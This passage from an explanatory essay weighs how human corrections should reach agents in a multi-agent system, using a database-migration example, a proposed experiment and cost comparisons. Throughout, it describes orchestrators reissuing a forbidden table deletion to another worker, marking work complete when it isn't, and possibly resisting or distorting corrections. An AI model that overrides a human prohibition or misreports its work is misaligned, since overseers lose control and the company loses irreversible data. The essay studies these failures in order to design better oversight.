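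A correction that arrives late could make A look disobedient, so in the main experiment the software should pause A after the copy until the correction reaches it. If the orchestrator never passes the correction on, the pause should end after a fixed time and the run should count as a delivery failure. A second round without the pause would measure how often each route is too slow, which matters most for corrections that go through the orchestrator.

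The researchers would take their measurements from the database and the software's logs, because the agents' own reports may be wrong:

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Prohibited actions | Attempts to delete "customers", with successful ones counted separately |
| Respawns | New workers that receive the forbidden task after the correction |
| False completion | The plan or the final report lists the migration or T2 as done when it isn't |
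| Deadlock | Every remaining party is waiting for another, and none can proceed |
| Livelock | The same order and refusal occur three times with no change to the plan or the database |
| Recovery time | Time from the correction to a workable plan that respects it |

Some runs will never recover, so an average recovery time over the successful runs would make a system that recovers quickly or not at all look better than it is. The researchers should also report the share of runs that recovered within a set time, such as an hour, and count blocked attempts too. A hold might prevent every deletion while the orchestrator keeps ordering them, which would protect the table but be wasteful and a bad sign about the orchestrator.

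The test needs two control groups, because otherwise a team that never deletes anything would get a perfect score. In one, nobody corrects A, and the team should delete the table as planned. In the other, the person corrects A and later withdraws the correction, and the team should then finish the deletion.

Six conditions and three types of correction make 18 combinations. Running each combination 200 times would give the experiment about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the deletion rate from 10% to 20%. The total would be 4,000 runs, including 400 for the controls. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with other tasks, such as ones where an email must not be sent or a file must not be changed, because a model might have learned to be especially careful with databases. They would need to record the exact model and software versions and vary the message format, which had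 a large effect on Zhang and colleagues' results.

Even this experiment would be too small to show that a system is safe for irreversible work. If none of 200 runs deletes the table, the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that runs a thousand such jobs a year could lose around 15 tables. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the researchers would need about 3,000 runs of that one combination with no deletions.

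## Whether these failures justify a single route for corrections

Without results from such an experiment, a developer has to choose a route for corrections largely by argument. The case for top-only routing needs five premises:

1. When a person corrects a worker directly, the orchestrator's plan can go stale.
2. An orchestrator with a stale plan may order the forbidden task again, build on work that nobody did, or wait for something that will never happen.
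3. Sending every correction to the orchestrator would prevent these failures.
4. It would not cause other failures that are as bad.
5. No other arrangement prevents the failures at a lower cost.

If all five claims are true, people should be able to correct only the orchestrator. The first two are sound as claims about what can happen, but the studies described so far don't show how often it happens. The other three are much weaker.

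### Does direct access cause the failures?

Premise 3 is true only if the failures depend on people having direct access to workers. Suppose they don't have it, and the person tells the orchestrator to keep "customers". The orchestrator cancels T2. An hour later, a summary that omits the correction replaces its conversation. The orchestrator then notices an old table that the original request didn't call for and sends D to delete it. The company loses the table even though nobody spoke to a worker.

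If the person corrects A directly, A can report, "The user told me to keep this table because billing reads it", and the orchestrator can check with the person and revise the plan, so nothing goes wrong. Direct access is therefore neither necessary for the failure nor enough to cause it. But it makes the failure more likely, because for a while A has information that the orchestrator lacks.

For an uninformed orchestrator to get the table deleted after A has obeyed the person, three conditions must hold:

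- The plan misses the correction, so T2 still looks unfinished.
- The orchestrator can order the deletion again, and the order reaches a worker.
- Some worker accepts the order and is able to carry it out.

Removing any one of them saves the table. The three positions differ in which one they remove:

| Position | Does the plan miss the correction? | Can the orchestrator reissue the task? | Will some worker accept the old order? |
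|---|---|---|---|
| Top-only routing | No, as long as the orchestrator understands the correction and remembers it | Yes | Yes |
| Direct correction alone | Yes, unless A reports it | Yes | A probably won't, but D will |
| Direct correction that also updates the plan | Only until the orchestrator reads the new version | No, because the software rejects the order | The order never reaches a worker |

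Top-only routing therefore relies entirely on the first condition. Direct correction alone removes the third condition for one worker, which isn't enough if the orchestrator can create another. The combined procedure removes the second condition immediately and the first condition soon after.

The first condition matters most for the other failures. If the orchestrator wrongly marks T2 complete or waits for A forever, it gives no forbidden order. Blocking the deletion would save the table in those cases, but the migration would still stall or end in a false report unless somebody corrected the plan.

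If the orchestrator is defiant, removing the first condition doesn't help, and top-only routing gives the orchestrator the only copy of the correction. The version check alone doesn't stop it either, as explained earlier. That leaves the second condition, which a hold can remove, and the third, which a missing database permission can remove.

A stop may also fail to halt everything, whichever agent receives it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks. Five can pause before an action to ask for human approval, but in all five, a parallel action in the same step went ahead during the pause. When a whole run was cancelled, some tools still finished their work after the caller had seen the cancellation. In more natural test tasks, models tended to make changes one at a time, so the approval problem may rarely appear in ordinary use. But the framework causes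 the problem, so sending the person's message to the orchestrator instead of A wouldn't fix it.

### Stopping, forbidding and redirecting

So far "correction" has mostly meant a request to leave something undone. People also ask workers to do something else, and the best route depends on which they want. Here are four corrections the person might give A:

| Correction | Urgency | Can people reverse it? | Effect on B and C | What the person must know |
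|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Often high | Usually, by resuming A, unless the stop left work half done | Delay | Whether A can stop safely at that point |
| "Don't delete 'customers'" | High if the deletion is near | Yes, by lifting the prohibition | B can't do the rename | Why the deletion would do harm |
| "Copy the rows in small batches" | Usually moderate, but high if the current method is slowing the live database | Usually | None, if A still produces the same table | What B and C need from A |
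| "Add new columns to 'customers' instead" | Low once A has stopped | Often at high cost, since later work builds on it | Their tasks may become pointless | Most of the plan |

The first two corrections are the most urgent and need the least knowledge of the plan. A change of goal is the least urgent and needs the most. A change of method may need little or much knowledge of the plan, depending on what A passes on. If "customers_v2" comes out the same, B and C don't need to know that A copied it in batches. If the new method changes a column name, both need new briefs.

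Redirections can also be harder for an agent to follow. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which users added to a request, revised it or retracted part of it midway. Even capable agents often continued with stale assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new goal. This suggests that a person who redirects A should check that A has dropped the old goal, even if the orchestrator agrees with the change. The tests don't favour either route for corrections, because they didn't involve a second agent ordering the old task.

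Better displays would let people make more corrections safely. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a prototype that shows a plan as a graph, with a point for each subtask and an arrow wherever one subtask needs data from another. Someone about to change A's output could follow the arrows to B and C. Zhou's OrchVis also lets the user see and change which agent has which task, and a person about to redirect a worker should check those assignments first.

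### Direct stops and centrally routed redirections

These differences make a compromise attractive. People could stop any worker or forbid it from taking a particular action, but would have to send new methods and goals to the orchestrator. A would obey "don't delete 'customers'" at once, and the orchestrator would decide how to finish the migration with both tables in place.

The compromise is unstable if a stop leaves no record outside A, because the orchestrator can then give T2 to D. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that stopping individual agents must be paired with reliable tracking of any work they have started or delegated elsewhere, and calls for safe ways to resume if the stop was unwarranted. With both added, the compromise is very close to the combined procedure.

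Stopping an agent is also hard to separate from redirecting it. "Don't use the live database" is a prohibition, but A can't continue without choosing another database. A workable rule would let A choose a substitute if B and C still get what they expect, and otherwise require A to ask the orchestrator.

Repeated stops can redirect a job too. Someone who forbids A from copying the table, and then from creating a new one, may leave adding columns to "customers" as the only option. Together, these small stops change the job's goal without anyone having considered the whole plan. The software can't determine whether the person intended this. After a second stop on the same branch of the plan, it could keep both stops in force and ask someone with authority over the job to review what remains.

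Stopping an agent can also leave work half done. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI agents with older machines. An escalator is usually safe to stop at once, so anyone may press the button. An abrupt stop at a chemical plant can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent. After a 2012 fire at a California refinery, the state's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown but give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the power to order one. This somewhat supports top-only routing, but only where stopping is itself dangerous.

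A stop can also become dangerous later. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it. The train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. Their action was reasonable, but the air pressure then leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

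A stopped worker can leave a similar hidden dependency. Suppose A had also been copying each new change from "customers" to "customers_v2". After the person stops A, both tables still exist and everything looks safe. An hour later B switches the company's software to "customers_v2", which lacks the last hour of changes. A stop should therefore come with a list of the ongoing tasks A was running, and somebody has to take over each one or shut it down properly.

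A direct stop could work like the passenger alarm on current trains. Perez explains that the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely. Similarly, A would stop at once if it were between steps, but if it had paused billing, as in the earlier example, it would restart billing first. A deletion should never count as a step that A may finish before stopping.

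The person also needs an immediate reply. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A person who tells A to stop and sees nothing happen may kill the whole server, which can leave far more work half done. A reply such as "Stopping after billing restarts, about 20 seconds" would make that less likely.

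### Comparing the costs

Premises 4 and 5 are about costs, which a simple calculation can compare:

Cost of direct correction = *H*<sub>direct</sub> + *pR*

Cost of top-only routing = *H*<sub>top</sub> + *qD*

Each *H* term is the expected harm before a correction sent by that route takes effect. *H*<sub>top</sub> is usually larger, because the correction must pass through the orchestrator and may have to wait until a worker finishes. *p* is the chance that a direct correction leaves the plan out of step with the work, and *R* is the average cost when it does. *q* is the chance that the orchestrator distorts the correction or refuses to pass it on, and *D* is the resulting damage.

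The following two examples, one of a reversible mistake and one of an irreversible mistake, use invented numbers. In the reversible case, A is writing phone numbers into "customers_v2" in the wrong format, and each minute of wrong work costs $2 to redo. A direct correction takes one minute to arrive and a routed one takes ten. If the plan no longer matches what A is doing, B and C work from the old format, which costs $200 to fix.

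In the irreversible case, A is about to delete "customers", which would cost the company $100,000. A direct correction arrives too late in 1% of cases and a routed one in 10%. Half of the plans that get out of step end with another worker deleting the table, so *R* is $50,000.

| | Wrong phone format | Deletion of "customers" |
|---|---|---|
| *H*<sub>direct</sub> | 1 minute × $2 = $2 | 1% × $100,000 = $1,000 |
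| *pR* | 30% × $200 = $60 | 30% × $50,000 = $15,000 |
| **Direct correction** | **$62** | **$16,000** |
| *H*<sub>top</sub> | 10 minutes × $2 = $20 | 10% × $100,000 = $10,000 |
| *qD* | 10% × $100 = $10 | 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 |
| **Top-only routing** | **$30** | **$15,000** |
| Direct correction becomes cheaper if *p* is below | 14% | 28% |

Top-only routing wins both times, though only narrowly in the second. That may be surprising, since a faster route ought to help most when the damage is permanent. But an unsynchronised plan can cause the same permanent damage, and it does so after the person thinks the table is safe. (The irreversible totals are slightly too high, because the company can lose the table only once.)

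The answer changes if the deletion is seconds away. Suppose a direct correction arrives too late in 5% of cases and a routed one in 50%. Direct correction then costs $5,000 + $15,000 = $20,000, and top-only routing costs $50,000 + $5,000 = $55,000. Premise 4 therefore holds for only some corrections.

A hold changes the comparison much more. If the direct correction in the original irreversible case also protects the table against every agent, the plan may still conflict with the correction 30% of the time, but the software rejects the deletion order, and the cost of each conflict falls to perhaps $500 of wasted work. Direct correction then costs $1,000 + 30% × $500 = $1,150, against $15,000 for top-only routing. Premise 5 fails here unless holds are very expensive to build and maintain, or often fail to cover the action.

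The formulas assume that the person is right and that A follows any correction it reads. However, someone watching only A may stop the wrong task, a mistake an orchestrator might have caught. A may also fail to follow a correction it has read. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) examined programming agents that received advice from a monitoring system while they worked. In nearly all of one group of failures, the advice was correct and arrived in time, but the agent didn't follow it properly. That advice came from software, but A could also follow only part of a human's correction. This risk exists on both routes, so *q* should count only the extra risk from going through the orchestrator.

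### What the three positions disagree about

Supporters of top-only routing can reply that *H*<sub>top</sub> is much smaller if people can interrupt the orchestrator and the orchestrator can interrupt A. Unlike A, the orchestrator can also weigh the billing engineer's request against the manager's midnight deadline.

Closely connected tasks don't always need central control, at least in the mathematical model in *When does coordination require centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008). The model describes a company whose division managers have private information and favour their own divisions. A greater need for coordination makes the managers communicate better with one another but worse with headquarters, so leaving decisions to the divisions can be best even when coordination is extremely important. Central control by an independent headquarters is better when the managers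 are biased enough and the need for coordination is also great enough.

The model also offers some support for the other side. Managers tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other, so headquarters can end up better informed about local conditions than the managers, even though it observes nothing itself. But these results depend on managers distorting the truth for their own benefit. A billing engineer might exaggerate to protect billing, whereas A's report usually goes wrong by accidentally leaving something out.

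Those who favour direct correction can reply that these failures come from bad reporting, so the reports should be improved. According to Anthropic's documentation of 23 November 2026, if a technical error ends a background worker's run in Claude Code, the orchestrator gets a message that identifies the error and includes the worker's last output. For a worker that a person stopped, the documentation describes only the cancellation notice mentioned earlier. A better notification could use the three parts of a worker's message in Feng and colleagues' system: a status ("copy finished, 'customers' kept"), a request ("cancel T2 and revise T3"), and evidence (the person's exact words).

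Defenders of the combined view can best reply to both that if ordinary code blocks the deletion, neither the orchestrator nor the report has to work perfectly. Critics can answer that the code has to cover every agent and every way of deleting the table. A developer who can't manage that may do better with an orchestrator that people can interrupt than with direct access and a hold that doesn't work.

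Much of the disagreement comes down to five facts about a particular system:

| Fact | Favours direct correction | Favours top-only routing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The orchestrator can't act until A finishes | The orchestrator can interrupt A within seconds |
| Fidelity | The orchestrator rewrites what people say | It forwards their exact words |
| Quality of notification | The orchestrator reliably learns what the person said and why | It hears only "not deleted", or nothing |
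| Task dependence | B and C don't rely on what A changes | Almost every change to A's work affects them |
| Trust in the orchestrator | It might ignore or resist the correction | It has a good record of carrying corrections out |

A developer can measure the first three by sending test corrections and reading the logs, and the fourth by checking the plan. Trust is harder to measure, because an orchestrator that passes on a hundred harmless corrections might still resist one that makes its goal impossible. For an irreversible task, it is safer to assume it might resist, and to remove its ability to trigger the deletion before anyone needs to correct it.
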